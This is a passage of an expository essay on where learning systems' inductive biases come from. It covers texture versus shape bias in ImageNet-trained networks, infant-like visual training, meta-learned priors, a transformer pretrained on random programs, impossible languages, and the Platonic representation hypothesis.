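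These experiments concern copying from a prompt, and the abstracts came with an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying was due to that instruction. The experiments remove one reason to doubt that the human-like errors in other studies came from training text, which is the assumption that a model wouldn't reproduce a habit its sources call a mistake. They don't prove that the errors came from training text.

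Invented words such as "wudsy" and "dalpist" prevent a model from remembering the answer, but it can still have learned from people how to generalise about categories. Cases where models depart from human habits are more useful. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested judgements about an effect with two possible causes. If a lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, you should become less confident that someone left the sprinkler on. People usually adjust too little, and most of the models adjusted more than people did. People also often assume that two independent causes tend to occur together, but most of the models did not. So these models had not simply absorbed the average person's habits, though they could still have learned the better rule from statistics textbooks written by people.

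Some agreement arises without copying human answers. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to judge things like an athlete's strength from a few match results. Before any further training, the models spread their confidence oddly, for instance by favouring multiples of ten. The researchers then trained them on answers that a program had calculated by the laws of probability, and their estimates also moved closer to people's. A means-ends theorist would expect this, since people and programs faced the same problem. But another language model had written the stories and the programs, so it had supplied the assumptions behind the calculations.

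The best way to avoid the confound is to test systems that have not learned from human writing. The networks that judged dots and shapes are one example, and they favoured simple shapes only when it helped. Forecasting models are another. They learn from long series of numbers instead of text, and their task is a harder version of continuing 2, 4, 6, 8. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test in which such models chose between a simpler and a more complex continuation of a series. They tended to choose the simpler one, and the largest version of the Chronos model did so more consistently than the smaller ones. The models did not get this preference from human writing, but they may have learned it from the numbers, because series such as a town's daily electricity use mostly do repeat themselves.

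## What happens when the data or the architecture is changed

Forecasting models may prefer simple continuations because of their design or because of their training data, and tests of already trained models can't separate these explanations. Researchers can separate them by training the same network on different data, or networks of different designs on the same data, and checking whether the preference changes. They have done this most thoroughly with photographs.

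### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A photograph of a cat usually shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a learner can recognise cats by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small detectors to every part of an image. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.) They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into sixteen categories. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent matched the shape. The figure was 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17 and 43 per cent for three other networks.

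Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on different pictures. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but made texture useless as a clue to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81 per cent of the time.

So the design had not forced the network to rely on texture, which is a sensible clue in ordinary photographs. The researchers also tested a version of ResNet-50 that could not relate features in one nine-by-nine-pixel patch to anything outside it. Such a patch is far too small to show an outline, yet this network's top five guesses included the right label for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 93 per cent for the unrestricted network. On repainted photographs, the restricted network's score was only 10 per cent.

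However, the preference for outlines carried over to the other collection better than the preference for texture did. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its five best guesses for only 16 per cent of the repainted ones, while the network trained on repainted photographs reached 83 per cent on the ordinary ones. Outlines helped to identify objects in both collections, but texture helped only in the ordinary photographs. This fits Norton's account of induction well, since each network generalised from the property that the facts in its own collection supported.

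### How much networks really rely on texture

Later work casts more doubt on the claim that networks are biased towards texture than on the claim that data can change this bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the shape score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 8 per cent and 2 per cent. The true rates are often low. When CNNs could answer with any label they had learned, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the conflicting images and the texture in 21 per cent. With clearer images, each showing only a shape or only a texture, they named 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures.

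The original images were hard for people too. Kim and colleagues recruited 88 people, who agreed fairly well about which shapes the images showed but poorly about the textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from people being unable to identify the texture.

The images may also have biased the networks' answers towards texture, because the repainting covers the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

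Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have led them to look for outlines. In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed one clue at a time instead of setting clues against each other. They smoothed the surfaces in a photograph to remove texture. They cut the photograph into nine squares and shuffled them to remove the overall shape, and into thirty-six to destroy the shapes of small parts as well.

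ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was removed from the pictures and 83 per cent when they were cut into nine squares and shuffled, but only 28 per cent with thirty-six squares. People kept 76 per cent with thirty-six. The network evidently depended on small shapes, perhaps an ear or a wheel, much more than people did. But a ResNet-50 trained by newer methods, which typically include longer training and more varied alterations of the pictures, kept 62 per cent. The design was the same, so most of the gap between the original network and people came from the training.

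The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that networks rely mostly on shape when trained on everyday photographs, on colour when trained on medical images, and on texture when trained on images taken from above, such as satellite pictures. Relying on texture is reasonable for satellite pictures, because a forest seen from above has no characteristic outline.

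### Starting with poor eyesight

People grow up among ordinary textures, so we still need to explain why they recognise objects by shape. One possible reason is that newborns see badly. Their vision is blurred and almost colourless, they miss faint contrasts, and their eyesight keeps improving for years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to filter a network's training pictures, starting with roughly what a newborn would see and ending with sharp images. The network was again a ResNet-50, and it learned from the same 1.5 million photographs as a network trained on sharp versions throughout.

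The ordinary network had a shape score of 34 per cent. The version of the schedule that most favoured shape raised this to 90 per cent, about the score of a four-year-old child. A version with a shorter period of poor vision reached 70 per cent and also recognised 65 per cent of ordinary photographs, against 63 per cent for the ordinary network. Eight networks of other designs, including transformers, also came to rely more on shape.

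The preference for shape was weaker when Lu and colleagues applied the same filters in random order. Earlier researchers had concentrated on blur, but when the filters were applied separately, blur raised the score only to 41 per cent, while poor sensitivity to contrast raised it to 73 per cent.

These scores come from the disputed images, but Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on abstract shapes hidden in pictures of natural scenes. The network with the infant's schedule named the shape in 36 per cent of the pictures, compared with 14 per cent for one trained on repainted photographs and 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore score well on images of cats with elephant skin without being good at recognising shapes.

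If children acquire the preference in this way, it comes from what they can see first as their eyes slowly mature, and they did not have to evolve a rule that shape matters more than texture. An animal or a machine with sharp vision from the start might go by texture and do just as well in a world where texture is reliable. The experiment shows that a slow start is enough to produce the preference in networks, which doesn't prove that it does so in children. Some independent evidence comes from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising configurations after surgery, perhaps because they missed the early stages of vision.

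Other changes to training have a similar effect. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), image networks relied markedly more on shape when language guided their training. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), networks learned to imitate another network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so produces pictures made up mostly of edges. The imitators' choices approached those of people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that networks that learn to generate images also rely much more on shape than CNNs that learn only to label them.

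On the published figures, large models that handle both pictures and text fall between ordinary image networks and people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues' *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports shape scores between 53 and 74 per cent when models had to choose a label. Rewording the instructions could move the scores as low as 49 per cent or as high as 72 per cent, without much effect on accuracy. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout named between 12 and 21 per cent of the hidden shapes, fewer than Lu and colleagues' own much smaller network. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

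### Priors that researchers choose

In the image experiments, preferences arose as side effects of the pictures. Researchers can also choose a prior first and then generate data that will give it to a network. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this approach to combine the strengths of two kinds of learner. A Bayesian model can work out the rules of a small artificial language from a few examples, because its designers give it a suitable prior over possible rules, but it is too slow to learn from large amounts of real text. A neural network can learn from real text, but usually needs far more examples. Their method works roughly as follows:

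1. Draw a small artificial language at random from the Bayesian model's prior.
2. Let the network learn it from a few examples.
3. Adjust the weights the network started with, so that it would have learned that language better.
4. Repeat this with many other languages.

The resulting network could learn a new artificial language from few examples and could also learn from ordinary English text. It had the same design as a standard network but different starting weights, so two networks of the same design can start with very different priors.

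In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to give a network the prior that everyday life might produce. They had a language model invent about ten thousand problems in which one quantity depends on another, as a person's weight depends on the calories they eat. They then trained the network on these problems until it could learn a new relation from examples alone, without further changes to its weights.

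About 75 per cent of the invented relations were straight lines, and most of those rose. The network learned rising lines more accurately than falling ones, and had more trouble with waves, as people do. It was also tested on scatter plots in which people had continued the relation by hand beyond the range of the data. Its answers were closer to theirs than those of a model trained on a prior that psychologists had written, with an average squared error of 0.022 against 0.042. If everyday problems have this mixture of relations, that might explain why most chains of students in the iterated-learning experiment ended with a rising line.

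But whether a relation rises or falls depends on what we choose to measure. The further a car drives, the more fuel it has used and the less it has left. If people tend to describe things so that quantities increase together, a language model will learn to do the same from their writing. Jagadish and colleagues compared their problems with real datasets and found them similar, but people had chosen what to measure in those datasets too. So the network may have learned partly about the world and partly about how people describe it.

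### A language model that had never seen a word

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) kept human descriptions out of the training data. They generated each training sequence with a small random program made of a few dozen connected units. Each unit holds a number and updates it by a randomly chosen formula. Most units update at every step, but some update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over longer stretches. The states of eight units determine the next symbol. A transformer with 300 million weights learned to predict 150 billion of these symbols. Every sequence came from a new program, so the transformer could not memorise any particular rule and had to learn to infer one from the symbols so far.

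The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Computers store text in bytes, each with 256 possible values, so a predictor that treats every value as equally likely needs eight bits to record each byte. After a million bytes of a language, roughly two novels' worth in English, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte. The languages aren't directly comparable, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The model also compressed source code, DNA sequences and written music better than two standard compression programs, though it had not trained on any of these kinds of data.

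This resembles Solomonoff's method, but the random programs come from a much narrower family, and what is simple for the model depends on that family. The model learned to predict the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a two-symbol sequence that follows a short mathematical rule, almost perfectly. A short program can also produce the binary digits of π, but after a million digits the model predicted them no better than chance.

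The experiment is strong evidence that a learner can acquire expectations suited to human language without human data. Some human influence remains, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the resulting models predicted natural language. Such selection can put information about language into a prior, much as natural selection put information about winter into young cuckoos.

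### Impossible languages

The model trained on random programs could adapt to six languages, but it might have adapted just as well to languages that no one could speak. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others had argued that language models are uninformative about human language because they would learn an impossible language, one that children could not naturally acquire, as easily as a real one.

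In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by altering English text and training a separate model on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in another they moved the marking on a verb four words to the right. Two of Kallini's co-authors, Futrell and Mahowald, discuss the study in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on their earlier article. They report that every altered version was harder to learn than English. Two critics, Bowers and Mitchell, had read the study as finding only two of the languages harder and concluding that models need no linguistic prior. Futrell and Mahowald reject both points and say the study attributed the difference to inductive biases that suit the structure of language.

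Shuffling the words of each sentence at random makes the next word harder to predict, so any learner will do worse, whatever its bias, and the comparison is less informative. The displaced verb marking is a better test, because a fixed rule determines where the marking goes and a learner that knew the rule would do no worse.

One of the two biases that Futrell and Mahowald think networks share with human language is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. In "the dogs bark", the plural noun is next to the verb form it requires. Moving the number marking four words away separates it from the noun that helps predict it.

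The other bias is towards low sensitivity, which means that a small change to a sentence usually has limited effects. A language in which a sentence is a question if it has an even number of words would be highly sensitive, because adding any single word would turn a statement into a question or the reverse. This rule is the parity function again, so a preference that researchers had measured with switches also seems to help with grammar.

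The models started without any knowledge of English, so they cannot have inherited this preference from human writing. But this doesn't show that every possible learner would share it. Languages have passed through many generations of human learners, and if they found local patterns easier to learn, those patterns would have spread, as rising lines did in the chains of students. Networks and brains might prefer local patterns for unrelated reasons.

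People can also learn what the preference disfavours. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which Musso and colleagues taught an "impossible" variant of Italian to people, who learned it about as fast and as accurately as the real language. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for at least some of these languages, and the biases are better understood as priors that evidence can overcome.

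Changing the task can also change which grammatical rule a network learns. Suppose a learner sees "The dog will bark" become "Will the dog bark?" and then has to turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question. One rule that fits the example moves the first auxiliary verb, giving "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Another moves the auxiliary of the main clause, giving "Will the dog that can swim bark?" People use the second rule, though it takes more grammar to state.

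McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that an older type of network, trained to turn statements into questions, moved the first auxiliary. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks could learn the human rule from the same data when trained on the more realistic task of predicting each successive word. The examples fitted both rules, and the training task affected which one the network learned.

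### The case for convergence

These experiments changed what learners prefer by changing their pictures, starting weights or tasks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that such differences become less important as networks improve. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that capable networks, trained on different data and for different purposes, are converging on a shared representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real things outside, because the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same reality.

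A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and items it treats as similar have similar lists. We can't compare these numbers directly across networks, because they mean different things in each, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Suppose we have a thousand photographs with captions. For one photograph, we find the ten others that an image network places closest to it. We then find the ten captions that a language model places closest to that photograph's caption, and count how many of them belong to the ten photographs. Two unrelated arrangements would share about 1 per cent of neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues found that better language models tended to agree more with image networks, though the agreement remained far from complete.

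They proposed three causes of convergence, and each has different implications for an alien learner.

Their first proposal was that the more tasks a system must do well, the fewer representations will work. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer are also good enough for judging distances, reading signs and predicting what happens next. If this is the main cause, an alien that lived in our world and did many of the same things should end up with a representation like ours, however it was built, though an alien with other purposes might not.

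The second factor was network size. If one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to express and find it. This could explain why large networks agree with each other more than small ones do, but it assumes that a best representation exists.

The third cause was simplicity bias. Huh and colleagues suggested that when several representations serve all the tasks equally well, networks settle on the simpler ones, especially when the networks are large. This cause gives the least reason to expect aliens to agree with us, because the bias depends on the design, and an alien's machinery might differ from our networks much more than those networks differ from one another.

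The measure shows only which of the tested items two networks treat as similar, not how the networks would extend a pattern to new cases. Suppose one network represents stones by whether they are green and another by whether they are grue. Given photographs taken before 2100, they would group the same stones together and get a perfect score. The captions are also a problem, because a person looked at each photograph and wrote down what seemed important. A language model that learned from such writing had indirect access to what people see, so some of the agreement between pictures and text may be agreement between pictures and the people who described them.

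Burgert and colleagues' results also limit the scope of the hypothesis. Networks trained on medical images and on satellite pictures relied on different features from those trained on everyday photographs. A defender can reply that these networks are specialised, and that one trained on all three subjects would have to use colour, texture and shape. That seems right, but then convergence depends on learners having broad experience of the same world.

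### Aliens that read our books

Philip Resnik raised a related doubt in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. He imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asked why the mechanisms in their brains should correspond to those in ours. One argument for expecting a correspondence is that hard problems have few solutions. Resnik replied that using language is a collection of very different problems, each of which might have its own solution. He also pointed out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins find it by listening for echoes.

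Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists could learn a lot from studying sharks, including what catching prey requires. They expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because they think people process sound, grammar and meaning together rather than as separate problems. They also grant that convergence may be possible in theory but not happen in practice.

Resnik's aliens are a fair picture of language models, but they are not very alien. They have learned from our books, so they start from the world as people have sorted and described it. Image networks also learn from material that people have shaped. People took the photographs, usually with the interesting object near the middle, and chose the labels, which in ImageNet include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Training a different architecture on this material shows what a brain unlike ours would learn from data that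 people selected and labeled.

One competent learner that lacks a preference is enough to show that competence doesn't require it. The networks that relied on texture recognised ordinary photographs well, so that task doesn't require a preference for shape. Agreement among networks is weaker evidence that a preference is necessary, because it may come from the photographs they were all trained on. To find out whether learners would agree without a shared human record, researchers need to vary the data as widely as the designs.

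The random programs of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich come closest to doing this, and they could be made stranger. Each program kept the same rules for a whole sequence, so the training data supported predicting that a pattern would continue. Suppose instead that every program had swapped the symbols for "green" and "blue" at the millionth symbol. For a model trained on those sequences, blue would be a reasonable prediction after a million symbols of nothing but green.
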